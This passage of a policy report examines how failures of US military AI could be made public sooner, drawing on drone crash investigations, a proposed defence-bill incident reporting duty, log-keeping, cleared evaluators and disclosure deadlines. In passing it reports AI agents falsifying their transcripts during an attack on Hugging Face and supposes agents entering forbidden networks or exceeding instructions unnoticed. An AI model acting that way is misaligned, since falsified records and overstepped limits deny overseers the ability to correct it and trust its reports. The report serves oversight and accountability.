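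Computers can also search far more of these records than a board of inquiry could. Anthropic found its first three incidents in about a day. If a military system kept records of the same quality, an investigator could find in a week what the Patriot's investigators in 1991 could not have found at all. Misbehaviour might then be easier to prove than a mechanical fault, because a broken rotor leaves no record of why it failed.

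This is right about what insiders could know, but they may know less than that, because a record is useful only after someone decides to search it. The search can also miss things, as Anthropic's first one did, and an AI may have falsified the record, a problem the Patriot's investigators did not have.

Better records help the public only if they reach someone who is free to speak. Hugging Face could publish its evidence within days because it owned the logs and had been the victim. The Army owns NGC2's logs, if any exist now, and the Pentagon or its contractors hold Maven's. Digital records therefore make it more likely that evidence of a failure exists, but the organisation that failed still decides whether to release it.

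## Proposals for making failures known sooner

The US armed forces routinely explain one kind of failure to the public, the loss of an aircraft. On 11 February 2024 an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, crashed just beyond the end of a runway in Africa. The crash injured nobody, and the Air Force did not announce it. The public learned of it later that year from an official accident report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. The pilot had not adjusted the throttle as the checklist required and then failed to add power as the drone descended.

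The armed forces have published nothing like this about any recent failure of their AI. A bill before Congress would require the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures, using methods from existing safety programmes. Crash investigations are the best-developed military example of such programmes.

### Two investigations of one crash

After a serious crash, the Air Force normally investigates twice. A safety board tries to prevent similar crashes. It promises witnesses, and often the manufacturer, that their statements will stay confidential and that the Air Force will not use them to punish anyone. A mechanic who left a bolt loose can therefore admit it before another aircraft takes off with the same fault. A separate accident board takes its own testimony, without that promise, and writes a report for public release. It can use the safety board's physical evidence but not the confidential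 statements.

The Air Force normally issues a public accident report only for Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, so the cost of the damage largely decides which crashes get one. Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, a mishap is Class A if it kills or totally and permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft other than a small drone, or costs at least $2.5 million. Class B starts at $600,000 and Class C at $60,000.

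The February 2024 crash cost $25.8 million, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. Another Reaper, worth $26.1 million, crashed into the sea in September 2023 after errors by an inexperienced pilot with an overbearing supervisor. The public didn't know about that loss either until the accident report came out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. The first public account of both crashes was official, which has not happened with any of the eight recent American AI failures.

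The investigation system is thorough but slow. Air Combat Command announced its findings on one crash 505 days after it happened (*MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released*, 2025). Outsiders can partly check the official record against the Aviation Safety Network's own list of losses. According to White (2026), about 40 Reapers had crashed since the United States increased hostilities with Iran in 2025, most of them shot down.

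Separating the two inquiries can also cause delay. A Reaper crashed in 2018 because of a faulty engine design. Employees of its maker, General Atomics, and staff at an Air Force engineering centre could not help the accident board because they had already seen the safety board's confidential information, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Crash Caused by Faulty Engine Design*. The problem could be worse for AI, because perhaps only a handful of a supplier's engineers understand a particular model and both inquiries would need them. To avoid this, the Pentagon would have to assign different engineers to each inquiry from the start.

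Accident boards also depend on evidence surviving. Task & Purpose describes a Reaper whose operator ditched it in the sea after the engine failed. The board found no fault with the crew, the mechanics or their commanders, but it could not establish why the engine had failed because nobody had recovered the wreckage. An investigator would have the same difficulty explaining a software failure without a log.

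### What would count as a crash for software

A failure in a targeting program creates no repair costs, so a cost threshold would rarely apply to it. A serious software failure in a small drone could also fall below the $2.5 million threshold, because the whole drone can cost less than that. The more useful feature of the aviation rule is that it depends on the outcome, so the Air Force can open an inquiry without first deciding whether the pilot or the engine was at fault.

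For decision-support software, the closest equivalent of a crash is a strike that hits something other than what the target file described. The Minab strike would have met that definition on the first day. The rule should not require proof that AI was involved before an inquiry starts, because the military told Airwars that it could not tell whether particular strikes in 2024 had relied on machine learning. The inquiry would first try to determine whether AI was involved.

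Most wrong outputs never lead to a strike. To catch them, reviewers could regularly check a random sample of outputs. Suppose a supplier promises 90% accuracy and reviewers check 50 outputs a month. If the promise is true, they should find about five errors on average, and ten or more in only about 2.5% of checks. Ten errors would therefore be a reasonable threshold for an inquiry, with a false alarm roughly every three years. A program that is only 60% accurate would reach that threshold in more than 99.9% of checks. This method would not have flagged Lavender, because the Israeli army already knew about its 10% error rate and had accepted it.

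Misbehaviour should be held to a stricter rule, under which a single act counts as an incident even if it does no damage, because small samples rarely catch rare acts. If an agent enters a forbidden network once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 50 runs will miss it 99.5% of the time.

### The reporting duty before Congress

The most detailed proposal is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the version a subcommittee released in May 2026. It would require the Pentagon to set up a central programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities during development, testing and field use. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, no federal programme yet does this comprehensively.

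The section defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does at least one of these things:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- performs much worse in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

The rule about approved limits covers misbehaviour well because it applies even when there is no damage. The rule about harm is weaker than its aviation equivalent because somebody must first decide that the AI caused the harm. After Minab, an official could have blamed the old database and filed no report. The rule about performance would probably not cover a laboratory experiment like the one on missile recognition, though an official could report the result as a vulnerability.

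Reports would go to an official chosen by the secretary of defence, who would sort them by whether they needed a response across the department, within one programme or locally. For the most serious group, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. Reports must be "prompt", but the section sets no specific deadline and does not list what they must contain. Each report should at least identify the software version, what its users had been told it would do, what it did, and who holds the logs. It should also list other units using that version, so that somebody can warn them.

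From 2027 to 2031 the defence committees of Congress would receive an unclassified annual report, with an optional secret annex, giving the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective action taken. Totals would be an improvement, but a reader could not tell whether they included a particular failure, such as the Lattice boats that stopped in May 2025. Statisticians also could not compare the totals with press reports to estimate how many failures both sources missed, because that requires matching individual cases. One line per incident, with the month and the type of system, would be much more useful.

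The programme would also need staff. GAO reports 378 uses of AI. If each produced two incident reports a year, the official would receive 756, or about three every working day.

The proposal is not yet law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) identifies provisions on AI incident reporting in both the House and Senate committee versions of the defence bill. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A motion to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, and in September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to POGO (2026). Those negotiations may change or remove the subcommittee's wording.

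There are also proposals for civilian versions, including bills in Congress. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub to which companies and whistleblowers could report voluntarily. In June 2026 Representative Deborah Ross introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which would create a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would instead require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce, and Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is intended to improve the tracking of AI incidents. These bills could reveal more cases like the break-ins of 2026. They would reveal less about failures on classified military networks, where a supplier may not see them.

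### Reports on autonomous weapons

The law already requires some reporting to Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The Pentagon's rules normally require senior officials to approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, in unclassified form, with the reason and the expected duration.

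These reports would help Congress notice a risky weapon before it failed, but they cover permission to use a weapon, not how well it worked. They also leave out most decision-support systems, because software that only proposes targets does not count as a weapon under those rules.

The House subcommittee's text would narrow this gap. It would make the Pentagon update its policy to cover systems, including Maven, that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, and set requirements for their testing and auditability. The Pentagon would have a year to write the policy, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

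### Keeping the logs

Section 1501 calls for timely access to relevant logs but does not itself require anyone to create or keep them. Access would not have helped with the NGC2 prototype, which had no log of its users. The U.S. House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the fuller version of the bill that the committee approved in June, includes a pilot programme on technology that links consequential actions to the person who authorised them. The technology could eventually show who approved a target, but the pilot programme would not create a general duty to keep such records.

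A useful duty to keep logs would specify what they must contain. For each target the software proposes, the log should include the kind of information missing at Minab, such as which data the software used and who opened the file, along with the software version and who approved the strike. It should also include the targets officers rejected, so that investigators can work out the approval rate. If officers approved 999 of 1,000 proposals, an investigator would have good reason to ask how closely they looked.

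The AI must not be able to change its own record. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, so a separate program should record each command as the system executes it. Engineers can also make later changes detectable by including in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. If the inspector general kept a copy of the latest code, a unit could not rewrite its logs undetected, and the inspector general would not have to store any secret data. This method cannot detect an entry that was false when the system recorded it.

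### Evaluators with clearances

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) propose that Congress fund independent testing of military AI at universities and federally funded research centres. They suggest starting with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already evaluate classified systems. Testers would use classified data to compare a model's target recognition with that of human analysts, and would repeat the comparison for each new version of the model. They would also measure how carefully officers check an AI's proposals when working at wartime speed, which no published test of Maven has covered.

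These centres would solve the clearance problem, but they would not be fully independent, because they rely on government money and may have worked on the systems they test. Carnegie Mellon, for example, had an agreement with the Maven programme. The Pentagon would probably still decide what the public could read, unless Congress required the results to be published.

Congress has already ordered more testing inside the Pentagon. The act for fiscal 2026 requires a team to write a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing major systems by January 2028. A major system is one that has at least 500 users a year and is not used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had not set up the team, although the deadline for doing so had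 passed. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track and classified programmes.

### Deadlines and protection for insiders

The House bill has a section on a report about the Minab school investigation and another on publishing an inspector general's findings about certain targeting operations. Both deal with particular disputes. A general rule could require the Pentagon to publish the basic facts of a serious incident within 60 days and an unclassified summary of the inquiry within a year.

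For Minab, the first deadline would have been 29 April 2026. The first two stages of the damage assessment had long been finished by then, so the Pentagon could have confirmed whose missile hit the school and whether the school was the intended target. In the 2003 F/A-18 case, a one-year limit would have made the summary public about eight months sooner.

Hegseth let both of the senators' deadlines pass, so a deadline needs a consequence. A law could require the Pentagon to give the defence committees whatever draft existed on the due date. Officials could still finish the report later, but they could not keep it from Congress by leaving it unfinished.

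The proposed incident programme would also protect service members, civilian staff and contractors who report a failure in good faith. They would not have to show a specific danger, which existing whistleblower law often requires. But the Wiley note points out that the protection covers retaliation only "on the basis of that report alone". The Pentagon could still act against a contractor because of the flaw it reported. The proposal also would not protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

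### How the proposals would have changed the cases

The table applies one test to each proposal, which is whether the public would have learned more about a known failure, or learned of it sooner:

| Proposal | Status | Would it have made a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | In both chambers' defence bills, not law | A little. NGC2's flaws might have appeared in a yearly total, long after the leak |
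| Reports on autonomous weapons | Law | No. They cover approvals and waivers, and most of these failures involved other systems |
| Mandatory logs | Partly covered by the House bill, not law | Yes, on causes. Logs might show whether Maven proposed the school, but only if somebody released the finding |
| Cleared outside evaluators | Proposed by Kane and Chaudhry | Possibly. They could have shown which errors Maven made, if Congress required publication |
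| Release deadlines | House bill covers particular inquiries, not law | Yes, more than the others. Basic facts about Minab would have been due by 29 April |
| Wider whistleblower protection | Partly covered by the House bill, not law | Very little. The new reports would go to the Pentagon, not the public |

Only deadlines would directly speed up publication, but they work best with logs. Without logs, the Pentagon could meet every deadline with reports that repeated what officers remembered. The press made the towboat's capsizing public in eight days, faster than any of the proposals would have. The proposals would help more with failures that no reporter hears about, like the two Reaper crashes.

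### The case for secrecy

Publishing an AI system's failures can be more dangerous than publishing an aircraft's. An enemy gains little from learning that a Reaper pilot skipped a step on a checklist. But an enemy that learns a program often fails to recognise missiles seen from almost overhead knows that its missiles are relatively safe from a sensor in that position. Engineers can often fix ordinary software in days, but correcting a model may require new data and retraining, and every copy has the same weakness until they finish. If the NGC2 memo had leaked before the Army fixed the flaws, foreign hackers would have known that the Army could not see their activity on its network.

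Reporting duties can also reduce what the Pentagon itself knows. Wiley's lawyers expect that AI contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if they have to report every vulnerability. Companies could also investigate less or write less down. Officers have similar reasons to avoid bad news. If a poor result automatically became public, the next team might choose an easier test, and the armed forces would then discover the weakness in a war.

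Aviation supports part of this argument, because its safety boards depend on a promise not to publish what witnesses say. The Pentagon can also object that reporting takes time. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Congress first, the public later

These are good reasons to delay and edit what the public reads, but much weaker reasons to keep failures from Congress, whose defence committees already handle secrets about weapons. The Pentagon could hold a confidential safety inquiry into every incident, including failed tests of prototypes. If the system was already in use or on sale, the Pentagon would also send the committees a classified account within 30 days, the limit Congress has set for waivers on autonomous weapons. The public would get a shorter account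 once engineers had fixed the fault, or after a year at the latest.

Excluding prototypes from the public stage would give officers less reason to avoid hard tests. It would also be consistent with Anduril's argument that failure is a normal part of development, without extending that argument to weapons the company has already sold. However, the public would not have learned about the missile-recognition program through this rule, though General Simpson could still have chosen to describe it.

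Security researchers already use a similar delay, often giving a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. For NGC2, a 90-day delay would have meant an official account by 4 December 2025, two months after the leak. Even then, the Army could have been required to say whether the network had begun to log its users, which the public still does not know.

Suppliers would have less power to withhold information if every contract required them to report failures. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, so it could more easily replace one that refused. They also answer the objection about speed by pointing out that soldiers adopt AI sooner if they trust it, a point also made in the Pentagon's own guidance.

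Some information would remain hidden. Members of Congress could not repeat what they read in a classified account, and a majority that supported the administration might not want to investigate. An edited public account might leave out the system's name, making it hard for journalists to follow up. The Pentagon would press for exceptions to the one-year limit, especially for weaknesses that engineers could not fix, and those may be the most dangerous. American rules would not cover the Israeli army's use of Lavender. And if an agent exceeded its instructions without anyone noticing, nobody would file the first report.
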